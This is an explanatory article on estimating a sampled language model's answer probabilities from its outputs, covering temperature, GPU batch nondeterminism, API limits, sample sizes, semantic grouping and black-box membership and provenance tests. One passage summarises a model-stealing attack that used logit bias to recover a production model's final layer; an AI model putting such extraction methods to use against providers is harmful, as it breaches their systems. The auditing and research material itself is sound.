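# Inferring the behaviour of a stochastic AI model from its sampled outputs

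## What an outside party can observe, and why the answers vary

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It picks its words partly at random, so it often gives different replies to the same question. Anyone who sees only the replies and wants to know how the model behaves in general has to infer this statistically, treating each reply as one observation of the process that produced it.

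Researchers say an outside party has black-box access when it can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but cannot see its weights (the numbers set by training) or its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). Most users of commercial models are in this position, as are most auditors and academics, and competitors who want to copy a model. They usually send requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software use the provider's model. Research on recovering a model through an API is called model stealing or model extraction, though auditors can use much the same methods.

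### From scores to a single answer

A language model works in tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of a word, and produces them one at a time from a fixed vocabulary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, give vocabulary sizes of 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA and about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4. At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

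$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the model's operator chooses. The probabilities are all positive and add up to one. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, because it cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction, so they depend on the logits only through their differences.

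Suppose a company has an AI assistant screen its payment requests. The assistant answers each request with one word, APPROVE or REFER, where REFER passes the request to a human. Its rule depends on the amount, and at one particular amount its logit for APPROVE is 1 higher than its logit for REFER. If each word is a single token and we ignore the rest of the vocabulary, the probability of APPROVE at temperature 1 is 1/(1 + e^−1), or 0.731, and the probability of REFER is 0.269. With only two options, softmax reduces to the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, of the gap between the logits. The temperature T divides this gap, so the probability of APPROVE is 0.881 at T = 0.5, where the gap becomes 2, and 0.622 at T = 2, where it becomes 0.5.

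As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so at that setting software simply takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Many systems also truncate the distribution before sampling from it. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In Google's example for its Gemini models, tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With p at 0.5, top-p sampling keeps A and B and excludes C. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4.

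The system then draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. The greedy reply is therefore not always the most probable one. For example, the first token might be A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, with three equally likely endings after A and only one after B. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a reply with probability 0.2, although the reply that starts with B has probability 0.4.

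A reply is a single draw from the output distribution, the probabilities that a model gives to its possible outputs for one input. If the payment assistant replies APPROVE once, its probability of approving that input could be 0.731, 0.99 or 0.3.

### Four targets, and two ways to score a copy

"Extracting" a model can mean four different things. The least ambitious is finding the most common answer to a given input, which is APPROVE in the example. The second is estimating the output distribution, here 0.731 and 0.269, which a company needs if it wants to know how many of its payments will be referred to a person. The third is finding an explicit rule that covers many inputs, such as the amount at which the assistant switches from mostly approving to mostly referring, and how abrupt the switch is. If the assistant's answers also depend on earlier requests in the session, the rule may have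 to be a state machine, which lists internal conditions and the events that move the system from one to another. The fourth is building a surrogate, a separate model fitted to the original's outputs, which can work even if it is as opaque as the original.

Carlini and colleagues, following a 2020 paper by Jagielski and co-workers, distinguish two goals for a copy of a model: accuracy, where the copy should match the original's performance on some body of tasks, and fidelity, where it should be functionally equivalent to the original on all inputs. In practice, accuracy means agreement with the right answers, and fidelity means agreement with the original model, including its mistakes. If the payment assistant wrongly approves duplicate invoices, a copy that refers them is more accurate but less faithful. An auditor wants fidelity because the audit is meant to find the original's mistakes.

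Because the model's answers are random, counting matches between single answers can rank a crude copy above a perfect one. Suppose someone built a perfect copy of the payment assistant and compared its answers with the original's, one pair at a time, at the amount where APPROVE has probability 0.731. The probability that both return APPROVE is 0.731 × 0.731, and the probability that both return REFER is 0.269 × 0.269, so they would agree about 61% of the time. A crude copy that always returned APPROVE would agree with the original 73% of the time. Comparing the distributions of answers ranks the two copies correctly. The standard measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. It is zero for the perfect copy and 0.269 for the crude one.

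### Why the same request brings different replies

Deliberate sampling is the most familiar cause of variation, and its visible effect differs greatly between models. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) tested a range of openly available models on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, asking each question ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a question as consistently answered if at least nine of the ten replies named the same option. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 53% of the questions consistently at temperature 0.3, 25% at 0.7 and 11% at 1.0. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B answered 98%, 96% and 94% consistently at the same temperatures. They tested only three models of that larger class, so the results only suggest that larger models are more consistent.

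Most of this inconsistency did not show in their average scores. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, the consistent share fell from 79% at the lowest temperature to 50% at the highest, while average accuracy fell only from 0.645 to 0.616. Someone who reran the whole test and compared totals would have concluded that the model was stable.

A less visible cause is reasoning that takes place before the answer. Many current models write out a long working text first, and that text is itself a random draw. The chance of APPROVE is then an average over all the working texts the model might have produced:

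$$P(\text{APPROVE}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{APPROVE} \mid r)$$

where r stands for one such text. An approval rate of 0.731 could come from a final step that is always a 73–27 lottery. It could equally come from two lines of reasoning, each taken half the time, one of which ends in approval with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.512. To someone who sees only the last word, the two systems look the same. And often the last word is all there is to see. Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, reasons before it answers unless the caller switches this off, and by default it returns the reasoning blocks empty; callers can ask for summaries. OpenAI offers a "pro mode", described in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, which puts more model work into a request and returns one final answer.

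According to the same guide, GPT-5.6 models can by default reuse reasoning from earlier turns when they answer later ones. If someone asks the same question ten times in one conversation, the tenth answer may depend on the previous nine, so the ten answers cannot be treated as independent draws. Starting a new conversation for each repeat avoids this problem.

Tools and environments add variation that doesn't come from the model's own probabilities. A payment assistant that looks up the payee's account balance will answer differently when the balance changes, and a model that searches the web will see different pages on different days. Caching can have the opposite effect, because returning a saved answer can make a model look more consistent than it is. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial services partly because those services may use undisclosed caches.

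The model behind a name can also change. OpenAI routes the alias "gpt-5.6" to a model called gpt-5.6-sol, and could later point it to a different one. OpenAI's API reference lists dated versions such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 beside the undated gpt-4o, and OpenAI announced a shutdown date of 10 August 2026 for gpt-5.2-chat-latest. Even with a fixed name, a sample can mix the answers of two models. Anthropic describes "claude-opus-5" as a fixed identifier, but callers can turn on an option that automatically reruns certain refused requests on another model, such as Claude Opus 4.8. Distinguishing such changes from ordinary variation requires a statistical test, which a later section covers.

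### Arithmetic that depends on other people's requests

Replies still differ under greedy decoding, even though it removes the deliberate randomness. Anthropic tells developers that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models. A common explanation is that models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out thousands of operations at once and supposedly add up partial results in whatever order the operations finish. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, makes a good case that this is not the main cause.

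The variation starts with rounding. A computer stores only a limited number of significant digits. With three digits, 1230 plus 23.4 is stored as 1250 instead of 1253.4. The order of addition can therefore change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

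Every logit is computed from long sums of this kind, so changing the order of addition can shift the logits slightly. But the order is fixed for a given workload. The lab multiplied the same two large matrices a thousand times on a GPU and got bit-for-bit identical results. The operations that a language model needs to produce text are repeatable in this sense.

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size changes with the workload. When the batch is large, the program that carries out an operation (the kernel) can assign each row of numbers to one processor core, which adds up the whole row. When the batch is small, there are fewer rows than cores, so some cores would be idle. An efficient kernel then splits each row into pieces, has several cores add up the pieces, and combines the partial sums. This groups the same numbers differently, which changes the rounding.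 Matrix multiplication and attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones, have their own versions of the problem.

The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which a caller can neither see nor control. No content leaks from one user to another, but other users' traffic changes the caller's logits by tiny amounts. This usually doesn't affect the output. When the top two tokens are almost tied, though, it can change which one is chosen, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

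To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, for 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", at temperature 0 and with 1,000 tokens each. It got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 of them began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". That split produced only two branches, so the others must have come from near-ties later in the text. The lab then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. The experiment establishes the cause, but it tested one prompt on one model, and the long answer gave the completions many chances to diverge. A one-word answer will vary far less often.

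The fix slows the model down. In a separate test on a smaller model, the lab needed 42 seconds for work that took 26 with the usual kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that similar kernels slowed SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, by 34% on average. SGLang also accepts a seed with each request, a number that fixes the random draws and makes sampling repeatable even above temperature 0. An outside party gets repeatable outputs only if the provider chooses to accept the slowdown.

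System nondeterminism also matters when the temperature is above zero, where comparing texts can hardly reveal it. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much the token probabilities themselves varied. They ran test questions 50 times on four small open models and four types of processor, each time in a batch with other questions. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90% varied in probability by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by 5% or more. The variation was concentrated in tokens with probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9. It grew with the size of the batch and was much the same across models and processors.

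Softmax explains the pattern. The logits moved by similar amounts everywhere, but a probability near 0 or 1 barely changes when its logit shifts slightly. With two tokens, a small shift in the gap between the logits changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times that shift. This factor is 0.197 at p = 0.731 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, about twenty times smaller. Fu and colleagues point out that system nondeterminism can swap the order of two tokens with similar probabilities, whereas changing the temperature stretches or squeezes the distribution but keeps the tokens in order. Their models had at most 12 billion parameters and each ran on a single processor, so a large commercial service spread over many machines may well vary more.

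A logit gap of 1 is therefore fairly safe for the payment assistant. The probability of APPROVE would have to fall from 0.731 to below 0.5 before greedy decoding switched to REFER, and very few tokens in that experiment moved by even 5%. But when the payment is close to the amount at which the two logits tie, the same request can return APPROVE at a quiet hour and REFER at a busy one, even at temperature zero.

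### What callers may see and set in 2026

How well an outside party can handle this variation depends on what the provider exposes. If the provider returns only text, the outside party has to send the same request many times and count the answers. Some services also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities. For the payment assistant, one such request would return −0.313 for APPROVE, which converts to a probability of 0.731 without hundreds of repeated requests. An adjustable temperature lets the caller choose how random the sampling is, and a later section discusses how useful this is. A conditional query, or prefill, fixes the start of the answer and has the model continue from there, so the caller can see what follows openings that the model would rarely produce by itself.

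Callers used to be able to see more of a model's token probabilities. Around 2023, several APIs returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens and also accepted a "logit bias", a number added to the logits of tokens the caller chose. Carlini and colleagues used this bias to push different tokens into the top few over many requests, which let them reconstruct complete sets of logits. From these they recovered the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models, up to a mathematical symmetry, for under 20 US dollars. OpenAI and Google later changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

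The newest models from the large providers allow even less control over sampling. Anthropic rejects any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value for Claude Sonnet 5 and for Claude Opus models from 4.7 onwards, including Opus 5. It recommends steering the models through the prompt instead.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top-p and log-probabilities from their requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support that setting, but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model of the family, do not. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users of the earlier GPT-5 series reported an error message saying that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, although one user still got some from GPT-5.1. Log-probabilities obtained with reasoning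 switched off describe the model without reasoning, and the same model may distribute its answers quite differently when it reasons first.

Google's models differ in how they handle sampling settings. A sample request in Google's *Content generation parameters* sets temperature, top-p, top-k and a seed for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Schmalbach's *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature...* reports, citing Google's migration guide, that temperature, top-p and top-k have no effect on those two models. This is more misleading to an investigator than a refusal, because the request goes through and someone who asked for temperature 0 can mistake ordinary samples for greedy output.

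Anthropic, at least, is also removing conditional queries, in which the caller supplies the start of the answer. It returns an error for these queries on Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and later models. It points developers to structured outputs, which fix the format of a reply but don't let the caller choose its opening words. OpenAI's migration instructions for GPT-6 do not mention conditional queries.

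An outside party that cannot make conditional queries can only sample complete answers and keep those that begin in the desired way. The expected number of requests per usable answer is one divided by the probability of that beginning. If the model produces an opening once in a thousand replies, each usable answer takes a thousand requests on average.

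## Estimating a model's answer probabilities by asking repeatedly

When a service returns only text, the simplest way to estimate the probability of an answer is to send the same request n times, count how often the answer comes back, and divide by n. If the payment assistant returns APPROVE 219 times out of 300, the estimate is 0.73. This estimate describes the model at the temperature used for those requests, and the next section discusses the choice of temperature.

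### How many answers a given precision takes

Another 300 answers would give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The investigator doesn't know the true probability p, so they use the estimate in its place, which gives a standard error of 0.0256 for 219 out of 300. When n is large, the estimate is within 1.96 standard errors of p in about 95% of repetitions. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 0.68 to 0.78.

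Solving the formula for n shows that a margin of ε requires n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/ε² answers. If the true probability of APPROVE is 0.731, it takes about 303 answers to estimate it to within 0.05 and about 7,553 to estimate it to within 0.01. A margin five times smaller takes 25 times as many answers. Someone with no idea of p can plan for the worst case, p = 0.5, which requires 385 answers for a margin of 0.05 and 9,604 for a margin of 0.01.

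The simple interval is unreliable when the estimate is close to 0 or 1. For 29 APPROVEs out of 30, it runs from 0.90 to 1.03, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error from each candidate value of p and keeping the values that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed frequency. For the same data, it runs from 0.83 to 0.99.

Finding the more common answer takes far fewer requests than measuring its probability. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. With two possible answers, it puts the chance that the more common one fails to win a majority of the sample at no more than

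$$e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$$

At p = 0.731, this bound falls below 1% once n reaches 44. The bound is cautious, and an exact binomial calculation gives 23. Both figures depend on the size of the lead, and if APPROVE had a probability of 0.51, the bound would require about 23,000 answers. The investigator doesn't know the lead beforehand, but sampling until the confidence interval excludes 0.5 produces more errors than the stated 5%, because each extra check is another chance to be misled. Fixing n in advance avoids these extra errors.

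The same counting works when the model chooses among many tokens, but now every estimate has to be right at once. *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models* (2018) sets its sample size this way, counting it as a failure if even one token in the vocabulary is off by more than a chosen margin. Adding up Hoeffding's bound over K tokens shows that

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

answers are enough to keep all K estimates within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. For a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, a single token needs about 18,400 answers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens about 76,000. A vocabulary 100,000 times larger costs only about four times as much.

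A margin of 0.01 is useless, though, for a token whose probability is 0.001. The error relative to the probability matters more there, and it is also roughly the error in the log-probability. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the probability requires 37 answers at p = 0.731 and 99,900 at p = 0.001. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, the estimate is almost always zero when the probability is below about 1/n. A later section covers such events.

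### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting identical strings fails for longer answers. A 50-token reply in which each token has probability 0.8 would turn up only about once in 70,000 requests. In a sample of realistic size, most strings occur once, so their frequencies are almost useless for estimating their probabilities.

Even short answers need some cleaning up before they can be counted. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) asked models for numbers, and some put a phrase such as "The answer is" before the number. A short program can usually extract the number. When the answers are sentences, the investigator has to decide which ones mean the same thing and count those together.

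One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The usual method puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), a separate language model estimates the probability of entailment in each direction, and both probabilities must exceed 0.5. The estimated probability of a meaning is the number of answers in its group divided by the number of samples.

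Researchers often summarise the groups by their entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Semantic entropy is zero if every answer means the same thing. For the payment assistant it is 0.58, compared with 0.69 for an even split. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the original version weighted each group of answers by the model's own probabilities for the texts in it, and a later version used counts instead, so that it needs only the text.

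Small samples miss some of the meanings a model's answers can have, which makes the model look more consistent than it is. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, note that studies often use ten samples per question. If the probabilities of the meanings are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, ten samples will miss at least one meaning on average when there are more than four meanings.

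They correct for this with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The method uses the number of groups that contain a single answer. If ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3, 1 and 1, there are two such groups, so the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. McCabe and colleagues treat this as the fraction of all meanings seen so far, so they estimate the total number of meanings as 4/0.8, or 5. This last step is only approximate, because Good–Turing coverage estimates the share of probability that falls on meanings already seen, rather than the fraction of meanings seen.

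Their final estimator combines this figure with a second one based on the entailment scores. They tested it on five open models and four sets of questions, comparing entropies from ten samples with a reference computed from 100 samples and the models' own probabilities. The estimator had a smaller mean squared error than plain counting in all 20 combinations of model and question set. On biomedical questions with Gemma 2 9B, for example, the error fell from 1.64 to 0.78. The reference is also an estimate, since nobody knows the full set of meanings a model could produce.

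Grouping also introduces labelling errors, which collecting more samples does not remove. Suppose the payment assistant explains its decisions in full sentences, and the grouping program mistakes 10% of approvals for referrals and 2% of referrals for approvals. The measured approval rate will settle at 0.731 × 0.90 + 0.269 × 0.02, or 0.663, however many answers the investigator collects. The investigator can correct for this by labelling a random subset by hand to estimate the two error rates, a and b. The corrected rate is (q − b)/(1 − a − b), where q is the measured rate, which here recovers 0.731.

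This correction assumes that there is a right grouping. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, used a language model to group answers by clinical meaning, without large-scale expert checks, and acknowledged that several groupings can be valid, depending on the level of abstraction. For example, ibuprofen and naproxen are different drugs from the same class, so the probability of "the same answer" depends on whether the investigator groups answers by drug or by class. For one clustering method, *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) derives an error roughly proportional to the number of groups divided by the number of texts. A larger sample doesn't reduce this error if new meanings keep appearing as fast as new answers.

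### Rebuilding probabilities one token at a time

Grouping discards the exact wording of answers. An investigator who needs the probability of a particular text can instead estimate the probability of each token in turn and multiply the results. At each position, the investigator sends the text so far as a conditional query, samples the next token m times and counts how often it matches the next token in the text.

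For the 50-token reply above, taking 100 samples at each position requires 5,000 requests. Sampling whole replies until this one appeared would take about 70,000. The errors at the 50 positions add up to a standard error of about 0.35 in the total log-probability, so the estimated probability of the whole reply is within a factor of two of the truth about 95% of the time. That is crude for a single text, but often good enough for comparing texts whose probabilities differ by factors of thousands.

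Repeated sampling is unnecessary if a service accepts a logit bias. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes a binary search for the smallest bias that makes a given token the most likely. That bias equals the gap between the token's logit and the highest logit.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, tested how well text alone can replace token probabilities for finding out whether one developer's model derives from another's. Language models tend to give slightly higher probabilities to text that appeared late in their training, so a derived model's probabilities should correlate with the order of the original model's training data.

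One study imitated a service that returns only text, using OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers gave the model 16 tokens from each of three million sequences in its training data and sampled the next token up to 16 times. They estimated the probability of the token that came next in the training data as the fraction of samples that matched it. They compared these estimates with the true log-probabilities using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures only how well two orderings agree. The correlation was 0.71 with one sample per sequence, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with 16.

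With one sample, each estimate can only be 0 or 1, so a correlation of 0.71 doesn't mean the estimates were close to the true probabilities. One sample was still enough for the provenance test, which gave a p-value (the chance of so strong a correlation if the models were unrelated) of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. The p-value was 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ with four samples and 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ with 16, so the evidence did not strengthen steadily with more samples.

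The method needs many requests, but each is cheap. Taking 16 samples for each of three million sequences requires 48 million draws. The team calculated that a test on eight million sequences of eight tokens, with one output token per position, would cost 179 US dollars at the May 2025 rates for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. At the same rates, making each of the 48 million draws as a separate request with 16 input tokens would cost about 384 dollars in total.

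Ranking needs so few samples because the noise only has to be smaller than the gaps between the probabilities. Suppose one token has probability 0.9 and another 0.2, and the investigator draws four samples for each. The standard error of the second estimate is 0.2, as large as the probability itself. Yet the estimates come out in the wrong order only about once in 400 attempts, and they tie less than 2% of the time. Tokens with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51 will often be ranked in the wrong order, but swapping two tokens with such similar probabilities hardly changes a ranking of millions.

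Testing whether a given model wrote a text demands more precision. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) did this by comparing how improbable the text is under the model with how improbable the model's own output would be on average. They made the comparison first with exact probabilities, then with frequencies from 10, 100 or 1,000 samples at each token position.

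The table shows two measures for three of the nine combinations of model and text. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen text by the model scores as more model-like than a randomly chosen human text, so guessing gives 0.5. The detection rate is the share of the model's texts that the test catches when it wrongly flags at most 1% of human texts.

| Model and type of text | Measure | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | Exact probabilities |
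|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, stories | AUC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 32B, stories | Detection rate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-NeoX Erebus 20B, news | AUC | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| GPT-NeoX Erebus 20B, news | Detection rate | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, Wikipedia passages | AUC | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 8B, Wikipedia passages | Detection rate | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

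AUC depends only on how the texts rank overall, and 100 samples per token brought it most of the way to the exact result. The detection rate is more sensitive to small errors because it depends on the few human texts that look most like the model's. On Wikipedia passages, it was still far from the exact result after 1,000 samples per token, which amounts to 200,000 samples for a 200-token text.

Radvand and colleagues also prove that enough samples preserve the guarantees of their test, but the number required is too large to be useful for planning. Their theorem requires a margin no larger than 1/(2K) for a vocabulary of K tokens. With 100,000 tokens, a 200-token text and a 1% allowance for sampling failure, that means more than 200 billion samples per position. In their experiments, 1,000 samples per position gave results close to the exact ones on stories and most news.

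In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) applied the approach to commercial models to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, since models tend to give such texts higher probabilities. They worked with whole words because an outsider may not know how a commercial model divides text into tokens. At each position they supplied the preceding words, sampled 10 to 100 replies and kept the first word of each.

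Counting exact matches often gives zero with so few samples, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Niu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for similar words. They measured similarity with a separate model that represents words as lists of numbers, and in most of their tests a word with a similarity of 0.8 counted as 0.37 of a match. They averaged the logarithms of the resulting estimates over the text. To strengthen the signal, they repeated the procedure with known training texts placed in front, and again with texts from outside the training data. This triples the number of requests, to about three per word per sample.

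The procedure took about 237,000 requests per model to test 240 short texts with ten samples per word. This cost $267 for GPT-5-Chat, $241 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $78 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The AUC for separating training texts from others was 0.91 for GPT-5-Chat, 0.66 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.78 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Pythia-6.9B, an open model, the AUC for the shortest texts rose from 0.68 with ten samples per word to 0.84 with 100, with little gain after about 70 or 80.

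These scores measure detection, not the accuracy of the estimated probabilities. The closest thing to a check on accuracy is a comparison on Pythia without the added texts, where exact matching with 100 samples gave AUCs of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.65 for three text lengths, and the model's true probabilities gave 0.64, 0.60 and 0.65. Partial credit did slightly worse than exact matching here, but clearly better with the added texts. Partial credit helps the detector by changing the quantity measured, because a word scores well if the model gives high probability to its near-synonyms.

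Niu and colleagues could not simply have the commercial models continue a text, so they instructed them to return only the next word. The resulting frequencies describe how a model responds to that instruction, and they may differ from the probabilities it uses when it writes the same text without the instruction.

### When the arithmetic fails

All these sample sizes assume the answers are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Caching, changes to the model and dependence between requests can each break this assumption, and this can't be detected from the standard error formula.

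If a service caches its answers, 300 replies may contain only one real draw. One can check for this by sending a second set of requests, each with a different, irrelevant reference number, so that no saved answer matches. If these return a mixture of APPROVE and REFER while 20 unnumbered requests all return APPROVE, a cache is the likely explanation. With a 0.731 probability of APPROVE, 20 independent draws would all return it only about 0.2% of the time. A small difference between the two sets doesn't establish caching, because the reference numbers could themselves shift the probabilities slightly. Frequent word-for-word repeats of long answers sampled at an ordinary temperature also suggest caching.

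Drift is a change in the model while the investigator is collecting answers. If the probability of APPROVE falls from 0.731 to 0.60 halfway through, the overall estimate will be about 0.67, which was never the model's approval rate. The investigator can record the time and the reported model version with each answer and compare the first half of the sample with the second. With 150 answers in each half, a difference of more than about 0.10 is unlikely to be chance, but a shift of 0.05 would usually go undetected. A later section covers more sensitive tests. If a study has several questions, asking them in random order keeps drift from looking like a difference between the questions.

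Answers can also influence each other, most obviously when they come from the same conversation. If an investigator collects m answers per conversation and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten answers per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 300 answers give an estimate only as precise as 107 independent ones would.

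To check for this, the investigator can measure how much the approval rate varies between conversations. With ten independent answers per conversation and p = 0.731, the rates should have a standard deviation of about 0.14, whereas a correlation of 0.2 between answers in the same conversation would raise it to about 0.23. When every request starts a new conversation, the investigator can instead check how often consecutive answers match, which should be about 61% of the time if they are independent. If some dependence is unavoidable, it is safer to treat each conversation as a single observation and calculate the standard error from the variation between conversations.

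## How temperature and truncation change what a sample reveals

The frequency of each answer in a sample estimates its probability at the sampling settings used. A different temperature would change the frequencies, and truncation may exclude some answers altogether. An investigator has to account for both to infer the model's underlying preferences from the frequencies.

### Samples measure preferences relative to the temperature

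Dividing the softmax probability of token i by that of token j cancels the sum over the vocabulary. Taking the logarithm leaves

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \frac{z_i - z_j}{T}$$

An investigator can use counts to estimate the log ratio of two outputs' probabilities. This ratio equals the gap between their logits divided by the temperature, so the counts alone give neither the gap nor the temperature. If the payment assistant approves with probability 0.731, the log ratio is 1, which fits a gap of 1 at temperature 1, a gap of 2 at temperature 2, or a gap of 0.5 at temperature 0.5. Multiplying every logit and the temperature by the same positive number leaves all the probabilities unchanged, however large the vocabulary. In statistical terms, the gap divided by the temperature is identifiable, meaning that the output distribution determines it uniquely, but the gap itself is not.

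An investigator needs to know the temperature to predict the assistant's answers at another temperature or to compare two services, but not to predict its answers at the current setting. If two companies host the payment assistant, and one copy approves 73% of the time and the other 88%, they could be running the same model at temperatures 1 and 0.5, or they could be running different models. With only two possible answers, the investigator can't tell which from the samples. With more than two possible tokens, the investigator can check whether the log ratios between token probabilities all differ by the same factor from one copy to the other, as they would if only the temperature differed.

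An investigator who knows the temperature can multiply the log ratio by it to get the gap. Some Gemini models reportedly accept a temperature setting that has no effect, so it is worth checking that the service applies it. For the payment assistant, 200 answers at temperature 1 and 200 at temperature 0.5 would be enough for this check. If the setting works, the approval rates should be about 73% and 88%, a difference of nearly four standard errors.

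Log-probabilities can also supply the scale. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), the OpenAI API and vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, typically return log-probabilities computed from the raw logits, which correspond to a temperature of 1 whatever the sampling temperature. If the payment assistant ran at temperature 0.5, the log-probability for APPROVE would still correspond to 0.731, but the assistant would return APPROVE 88% of the time. Anyone who took 0.731 as the approval rate would underestimate it by about 15 percentage points. Comparing the two figures would let them calculate that the temperature was 0.5.

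The formula holds for the choice of a single token but not for whole replies. In the earlier example of greedy decoding, the single reply starting with B is the most common at temperature 1, with probability 0.4, while each of the three replies starting with A has probability 0.2. At temperature 0.25, the probability of A rises to 0.835, so each reply starting with A has probability 0.278 and the one starting with B has only 0.165. Changing the temperature can therefore change which reply is the most common, even though it never changes how the tokens at a given step rank by probability.

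The same applies to models that reason before they answer, and an investigator who can set the temperature can learn from it. Two systems described earlier both have an approval rate of 0.731 at temperature 1, one from a single random draw at the end and the other from a mix of two lines of reasoning. At temperature 0.5, the first would approve 88% of the time and the second about 76%, provided its two lines of reasoning stayed equally common. The investigator could tell them apart with a few hundred answers at that temperature.

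### How much one answer reveals about the gap

Even when the temperature is known, some temperatures are much better than others for measuring a gap. With two tokens and a gap of d, the probability of the preferred one is p = 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)). A small change in d changes p by p(1 − p)/T times as much. A single answer, scored as 1 or 0, has variance p(1 − p). The Fisher information, the standard measure of how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity, is the square of the first expression divided by the second:

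$$I = \frac{\left(p(1-p)/T\right)^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

With n answers, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(nI). The table applies this to the payment assistant, whose gap is 1.

| Temperature | Probability of APPROVE | Information per answer | Answers for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.059 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 510 |
| 0.42 | 0.915 | 0.439 | 230 |
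| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.166 | 600 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.005 | 22,000 |

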